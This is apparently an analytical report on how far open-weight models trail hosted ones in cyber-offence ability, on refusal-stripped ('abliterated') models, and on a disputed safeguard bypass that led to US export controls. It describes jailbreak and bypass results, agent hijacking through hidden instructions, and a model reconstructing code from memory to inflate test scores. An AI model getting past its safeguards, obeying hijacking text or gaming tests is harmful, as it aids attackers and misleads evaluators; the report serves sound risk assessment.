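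David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, gave four pairs of models 30 small security tasks, five times each. The models had to inspect code, use tools and produce evidence about a flaw in a closed test environment. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, used newer models and flaws from real software. ("Abliterated" is a common label for models whose refusals have been removed.) In their web tasks, the agent must exploit flaws in web applications. In their crash tasks, the agent receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

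| Study | Model and tasks | Attempts per version | Successes, original | Successes, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | Gemma 4 31B | 150 | 1 | 21 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 150 | 0 | 16 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 150 | 8 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Zabihi and Pelaseyed | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, web tasks | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, crash tasks | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| | GLM-5.3 Flash, web tasks | 78 | 23 | 23 |
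| | GLM-5.3 Flash, crash tasks | 120 | 22 | 36 |

The two Gemma results are not clear evidence that refusals were holding the models back, because the original 31B model did not refuse in any of its runs. It read the right files but often failed to name the faulty piece of code, and telling it that the work was authorised didn't help. The stripped Gemma models were also better at ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security, so they probably differed from the originals in more than their willingness to answer.

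Llama had the opposite result. Its stripped copy failed mostly because it couldn't use the tools properly. David and Gervais recorded tool failures in 124 of its 150 runs, against 35 for the original. A different stripped copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its cyber knowledge almost intact in the FAR.AI study, so a model can apparently keep its knowledge and still fail as an agent.

None of these models performed well in absolute terms. The Gemma gains came from finding flaws, checking whether an attacker could reach them and writing reports. No model in the study, with or without safeguards, solved the harder tasks of proving that a flaw could be triggered or confirming that a repair worked.

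Results for the newer models are also inconsistent. Only one of the four differences that Zabihi and Pelaseyed measured was statistically clear. GLM went from 22 to 36 successes on the crash tasks after its safeguards were removed, but if one task had turned out differently, the result would have been inconclusive. The difference reversed when outside services ran their own original and stripped versions of GLM-5.3 Flash on the same 120 tasks, with the original solving 69 and the stripped version 56. The two sets of tests used different software and possibly different copies of the model, so it's hard to know which to believe. With DeepSeek set to its maximum effort, the original did better than the stripped version on the web tasks, 22 successes to 14.

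Zabihi and Pelaseyed also searched the 41 cases where only the stripped model had succeeded and found no refusals by the original model. In 40 of them, the original had run out of steps or the record showed no clear finish. This suggests the stripped models' extra successes did not come from a greater willingness to help, but the search covered only excerpts of the records and could have missed refusals.

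The study has other weaknesses. Its authors work for a company, Superagent Technologies, and ran each task only once per model and setting. They used copies that other people had stripped of safeguards and did not independently check that these refused less than the originals. The results may reflect the two particular copies they downloaded more than safeguard removal in general.

Some of the same uncertainty affects Li and colleagues' study of single answers to defensive security questions. They compared Gemma 4 31B and a Qwen model with public copies stripped of their safeguards. The originals tended to be better at simple diagnosis, such as deciding whether code contained a flaw, especially when the question used neutral language. The stripped copies did better at locating flaws and at the early stages of repair. In Java, 32.8% of the stripped Gemma's patches compiled into runnable programs,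 compared with 9.0% of the original's, though a patch that compiles may still leave the flaw in place.

Both versions usually gave usable answers in that study too, so outright refusals explain little of the difference. Refusal training may make some models vaguer or more hesitant about security work even when they agree to help. The stripped copies may also have been better trained for these tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run every task several times on matched copies whose only known difference is the removal of safeguards.

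The best copy of a model without safeguards matters more for judging danger than the average one. People can discard a damaged copy and download another, so the failure of one Llama copy is weak evidence that models without safeguards are harmless. The Gemma results are equally weak evidence that removing safeguards makes models better at carrying out attacks.

### Side effects and the largest models

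Removing safeguards can change a model's judgement in ways that tests of knowledge miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared bets on rises and falls by Gemma and Qwen models with and without their safeguards. Without them, Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own answers, but Gemma became less confident overall and Qwen more confident. Fafuła ruled out a loss of ability to follow instructions as the cause.

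None of the versions showed any real skill at the bets, so this was a change in behaviour, not an improvement. It could still matter in a long task, because an overly optimistic agent might persist with a failing approach or report success too soon. However, Fafuła's experiment did not test security work.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, which matter most. Removing safeguards tends to get harder as models grow, and attempts can fail or leave the model noticeably worse. Size is also a practical obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues could not remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama with their standard software on a machine with eight high-end processors, so they had to write a separate version of the software for it. Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many.

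Hardware limits who can strip a very large model, but a well-funded group could do it and offer the stripped model to others as an online service. Researchers have already reported targeted removal of refusals on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In the FAR.AI results, the largest Llama lost less answer quality than the smaller ones. Removing safeguards may therefore be harder on a very large model but do less damage when it works. It is not publicly known whether this holds for the newest models, and the agent comparisons on Gemma, Qwen, Llama and the two Flash models are not enough to determine it.

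## Government tests of cyber-offence in open-weight models

British and American government testers examined the largest open-weight models with their refusal training intact. This training had little effect on the cybersecurity results because the models rarely refused, so the results are the best public evidence of how well someone could attack a computer system with a downloaded copy, and of how far such copies trail the best hosted models.

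### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted models in cybersecurity. It tested two candidates for the most capable open-weight model, GLM-5.2 and Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for hosted models with similar scores. The lag is the time between the hosted model's release and the open-weight model's.

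| Open-weight model | Closest match on 70 skill tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Got as far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Fell below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the two models it was compared with at all four difficulty levels of the skill tasks. On the cyber range, a simulated corporate network, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than skill tasks.

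The main estimate was a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro doesn't quite fit this estimate, since it did worse on the range than a seven-month-old model that was not itself at the frontier. The narrowing is plausible but not firmly established, because the two estimates overlap, the newer one covers only two models, and the older one comes from internal tests that outsiders can't check.

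The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At list prices, a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. UK AISI also compared pairs of models on skill tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 $12.50. UK AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

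V4-Pro's safeguards barely impeded the testing. The model occasionally refused a skill task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but UK AISI easily got past those refusals.

### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to Opus 4.6. It put the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind in general. These are CAISI's scores on its two main cyber tests, with the hosted models' system-level safeguards off:

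| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.8 on the capture-the-flag challenges but scored only a little over half as much on ExploitBench. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest American models.

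The safeguard results were also mixed outside cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American models.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act on the attacker's behalf. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI's automated search for new attacks also needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against American hosted models. This resistance helps protect a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own email, but not the victims of someone who uses the model to attack others.

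### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. They call it preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

The assessment compares K3 with leading American models, which it does not name. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that these models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 ever achieved full code execution, the benchmark's highest level.

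| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

A score of 32% is about what a model would get if it triggered the flaw in every task but got no further. K3 could therefore do much of the early work of an attack on Chrome's engine, but it completed none in 41 tasks. If the tasks are typical of such flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

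K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and any true rate from roughly 0.3% to 45%, the usual 95% interval, fits the result reasonably well. At a rate of 0.3%, ten runs would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time, and at 45% they would produce one success or none only about 2% of the time.

Four publicly released hosted models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. K3 was very probably less reliable than the best hosted model, because two equally good models would differ by as much as one success against seven only about 2% of the time. The interval for seven out of ten is still wide, at about 35% to 93%, and overlaps K3's. The average step is a better basis for comparison because it also uses information from the failed runs.

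A low success rate should not reassure defenders much, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The security company Irregular also ranked K3 above GLM-5.2. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges in the same set. K3 made progress on a harder set but had no confirmed solutions.

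### Scores that ordinary users can't reach

The American models' scores come from versions the public can't use, which lack system-level safeguards. K3 ran with its own safeguards, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its scores are close to what any user would get.

An ordinary customer of a hosted model gets much less than the leaders' 76%. In Anthropic's own test, for example, Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt. For someone without special access, the best open-weight model may therefore be more useful for an attack than a much stronger hosted one, depending on how well the hosted model's safeguards hold up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

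The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 agrees with CAISI's attack-writing test but not with CAISI's test of openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused. Whether the model refuses seems to depend on how openly malicious the request is. SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks, but the cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is weak because that model's test was incomplete. The government tests, which were run with the outer safeguards off, are a better guide to relative ability.

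### Did filtered training data hold Kimi K3 back?

K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so Claude's answers would include plenty of general knowledge and programming but little about writing attacks. A model trained on them might learn to code well without learning to exploit flaws.

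Nobody has tested this theory. The Decoder treats the government results as support for it, but those results show only the weakness the theory was meant to explain. A proper test would need Moonshot's training records, or two otherwise identical models, one trained on filtered answers and the other on unfiltered ones.

There are also reasons for doubt. The public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before K3 came out, because Anthropic took it offline for much of June. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models, but that is a different accusation. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into training K3 for security work. Such training can make a large difference, as Z.ai's next model showed.

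### Tests from August to December

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

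CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite that assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview five months earlier, could build complete attacks on its own. Simple bypasses worked on its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that contrast.

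Irregular's results on refusals were similar. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 multistage attack scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found signs that memorised training data may inflate some scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reconstructed parts of the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. Turning off internet access doesn't prevent this, and Irregular has seen hosted models reconstruct code from memory too.

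Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On 8 December, UK AISI announced that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges that had stronger security measures, a level no open-weight model had reached before.

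One of the new ranges, "Doing Life", partly addresses the criticism that "The Last Ones" is too easy. It simulates a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods turned off (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With so few attempts, either model could be considerably better than the other.

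UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and Faisal puts its cost at about $42 per successful run. It was still level with the model that had represented the hosted frontier in June, whatever Moonshot did to reduce its offensive abilities.

Neither model could finish Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already finished it. By the time an open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5, the leading models had improved again.

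### The lag as preparation time

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. When a developer gives them access to a powerful hosted model, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before anyone can download a comparable model. Testing the American models with safeguards off makes sense for this purpose, because vetted defenders can get something close to that version. Organisations without such access benefit less from the delay, though they can still install the resulting repairs.

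K3.1 Pro was released about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights came out five months after Mythos 5. UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI finds a somewhat longer gap, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the hosted frontier on Epoch's combined cyber index.

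Estimates of how far an open-weight model trails the frontier depend on the tests used. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind across cybersecurity, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). On UK AISI's cyber skill tasks, the same model was only five months behind. UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to judge other abilities, so the lag in biology could be different.

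The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best hosted models gain 40 points a month on CAISI's scale and open-weight models follow five months behind. The difference is then 200 points, which gives the hosted model about 3.2 times the odds of solving a given task. If both groups later gain 80 points a month, the same five-month lag becomes a difference of 400 points, or ten times the odds. K3 could therefore be only months behind the leaders and still score far below them.

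The past lag is also a weak basis for forecasts. In July UK AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. K3.1 Pro has since matched a later model, Mythos 5, on the new ranges, but that doesn't show when an open-weight model will complete Zero Energy. That depends on how fast a few companies improve their training and whether they choose to publish the weights of the resulting models.

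Defenders may not be able to use all the time they get. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can later stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated. He told reporters that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week.

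Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result on 1 December. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". NCSC wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The urgency makes sense even with a lag of several months. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn that information into an attack.

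## The disputed bypass of Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department issued an export-control order on 12 June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

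### What Amazon's researchers found

The report came from researchers at Amazon, who tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. According to Anthropic, they got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by company founder Katie Moussouris, gives more detail. Anthropic had shown her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to look for security problems but then helped with requests that resembled routine defensive work. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing repairs.

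The researchers therefore knew about the flaws in advance. Testers normally use known flaws so that they can check a model's answers. But this means the report is not evidence either way about whether Fable 5 could find unknown flaws in real software.

Amazon has said very little in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

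Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose by raising a false alarm, though it also develops competing models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

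### The administration's account

Administration officials thought the bypass was far more serious than Anthropic did. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The sources for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made the weaker claim that Amazon had reached "portions" of the model that posed a national security threat. Axios also reports that at least five other companies called officials, but does not describe any findings by those companies.

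A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the government had also run its own tests. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient. Neither account gives test results. The NSA may have made its decision before that review, since Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

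Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to suspicions that a China-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos. According to Nolan, Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass that Amazon found. Such use would make the bypass much more worrying, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

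The administration also complained about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summarised the company's first response as "this is not a real issue", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). People close to Anthropic say it never refused to fix anything. They say the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat.

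Officials say they had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Although the two accounts seem to conflict, in both of them Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and still had the models online when the order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. The administration seems to have treated Anthropic's decision not to withdraw the models immediately as a refusal to fix them, though a company can be willing to fix a model without immediately withdrawing it.

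They also disagree about the release itself. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of recklessness. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic first responded publicly the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

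Anthropic also pointed to its testing before launch, in which the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them had found a universal bypass, and Anthropic said that was still true on 30 June. The company expects that someone will probably find one eventually, and has never claimed that such a bypass is impossible. It planned to make universal bypasses very hard to develop and to use monitoring to catch any that worked.

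The 12 June statement did not mention that Fable 5 had produced exploit code. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June but still classed the bypass as minor, saying it involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

This is a fair description of what Amazon's researchers were doing. But Anthropic's explanation of its classifiers lists the search for vulnerabilities among ambiguous requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. Even if the flaws in this test were not useful to an attacker, the same answers could help someone with worse intentions.

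### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison it ran after the withdrawal. The company gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

It also tried to reproduce the single exploit demonstration with five other Claude models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight succeeded, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small and inexpensive models.

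If these results are right, the bypass provided little or no uplift on the tasks Amazon tried. An attacker could get this kind of help from a weaker model and would have no reason to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The comparison can't show how much the bypass would help with harder tasks. Every model passed the exploit test, so the test was too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, and it might do much better than Haiku on a difficult target if the same technique still worked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models. That is true of the reported results, but harder tests would be needed to show that it is true of the technique in general.

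The comparison also doesn't show whether a worse bypass exists. The thousands of hours of failed attempts are better evidence, but they show only that a universal bypass is hard to find.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, when it badly wanted its models back online. Its announcement gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or only occasionally. Anthropic had already made the basic argument to officials on 12 June, before the order, but did not persuade them.

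### Outside opinions

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and went further, writing that the behaviour was not a bypass at all, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defence. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique but also blocks more ordinary programming work, so she was wrong about whether it could be fixed and partly right about the harm to the model's usefulness.

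Her assessment is the closest thing to an independent review of Amazon's report. She has relevant experience, including a seat on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she publicly campaigned against the order.

On 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories. They argued that Mythos-class models were skilled at discovering software flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good" at it, and that other models, including Kimi's, could do what Amazon had shown. They also said the order took the best tools away from defenders.

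The letter is useful evidence of what security teams were already doing with other models, but weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote at the time that her fellow signatories had not read it. The broader claim about Mythos-class models is also doubtful, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Mythos 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench.

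In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said Fable 5 had produced a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw and that both attackers and defenders can use. He said only the Mythos models could turn that code into a complete attack without human help. Nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux's core code and ask for every security flaw, he said, and Amazon was not claiming otherwise. This distinction between the models depends on Fable 5's safeguards continuing to block the more dangerous tasks.

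CAISI's view is known only second-hand. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still fail to stop the technique that the agencies wanted blocked.

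### Demonstrated harm or underlying ability

Much of the dispute is over whether a government should judge a bypass by what it has produced so far or by what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely. Anthropic and most of its defenders took the first approach, while the administration leaned towards the second. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. On this view, Amazon's findings matter because they show that the safeguards can fail, even if the flaws themselves were trivial.

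The R Street Institute, a US think tank, raised one of the critics' main objections. It pointed out that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict, and argued that a genuine security concern would have led to consistent controls. This objection is strong against a rule based on what the bypass produced, but weaker against one based on the model's ability, because bypassing the safeguards of a more capable model is more dangerous. The government would still have to say how capable a model must be for the rule to apply, and capability rankings can differ by test. In CAISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 scored below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but above it on capture-the-flag challenges.

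The demonstrated harm understates what a determined attacker might do, because responsible testers use known flaws and stop once they have made their point. An attacker who found something worse would keep it secret, so the public might first learn of it from a real attack.

But the model's capabilities don't explain why the government acted when it did. Fable 5 was just as capable on 9 June, and Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow bypasses were likely. Suppose an official thought before the release that someone had a 5% chance of finding a universal bypass within a month. The discovery of an expected narrow bypass might raise that estimate to 6%. If a 6% risk justifies withdrawing the model, a 5% risk nearly justifies blocking its release. Amazon found the bypass within days, which might have surprised officials more than this example assumes. Officials also say that Anthropic's reaction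 made them less confident in how it would handle a worse problem.

The administration asked for a repair and let the models return after Anthropic had made one. A rule based only on ability would also make such repairs pointless, because changing the classifiers does not remove the ability from the weights. The administration seems to have weighed the model's ability, the state of the safeguards and its own trust in the company.

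Critics objected that the government acted without published criteria. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Senator Mark Warner complained of much the same in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, and suggested that the administration's hostility to Anthropic might have played a part. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

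No developer could meet a standard that required models to resist every bypass. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, a security research community that helped draft the open letter, describes vulnerability to bypasses as a basic limitation of language models. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop all new releases. But waiting for someone to demonstrate serious harm is also risky, especially with an open-weight model, which its developer can't correct after release.

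Testers could have settled much of the argument about Fable 5 by using Amazon's technique on the harder ExploitBench tasks and comparing the results with the known scores. If Fable 5 had performed like Mythos 5, the administration would have been right that the bypass gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor would have been much more convincing if the classifiers had blocked the technique or Fable 5 had done no better than Opus 4.8. The government may have run a similar test, but officials have described only the conclusion of its testing.

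## How the United States used export controls to withdraw a released model

The order of 12 June was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He did not formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic saw no way to comply that evening except by turning both models off for everyone.

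### The letter and its legal basis

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and published it on 16 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

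Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Export Administration Regulations normally list publicly which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system within the Commerce Department, can also inform a single company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft for comment first. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China as recently as 2025. BIS had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

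Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

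Neither ground requires the item to have a number on the government's public list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration had created a number for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the number covered weights, not access to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats classification as a route Commerce could have taken instead.

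Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it.

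Lutnick's requirement also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

Under the rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic's statement used the term "foreign national", which is slightly too broad because it includes permanent residents with foreign passports.

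### From a nationality rule to a worldwide shutdown

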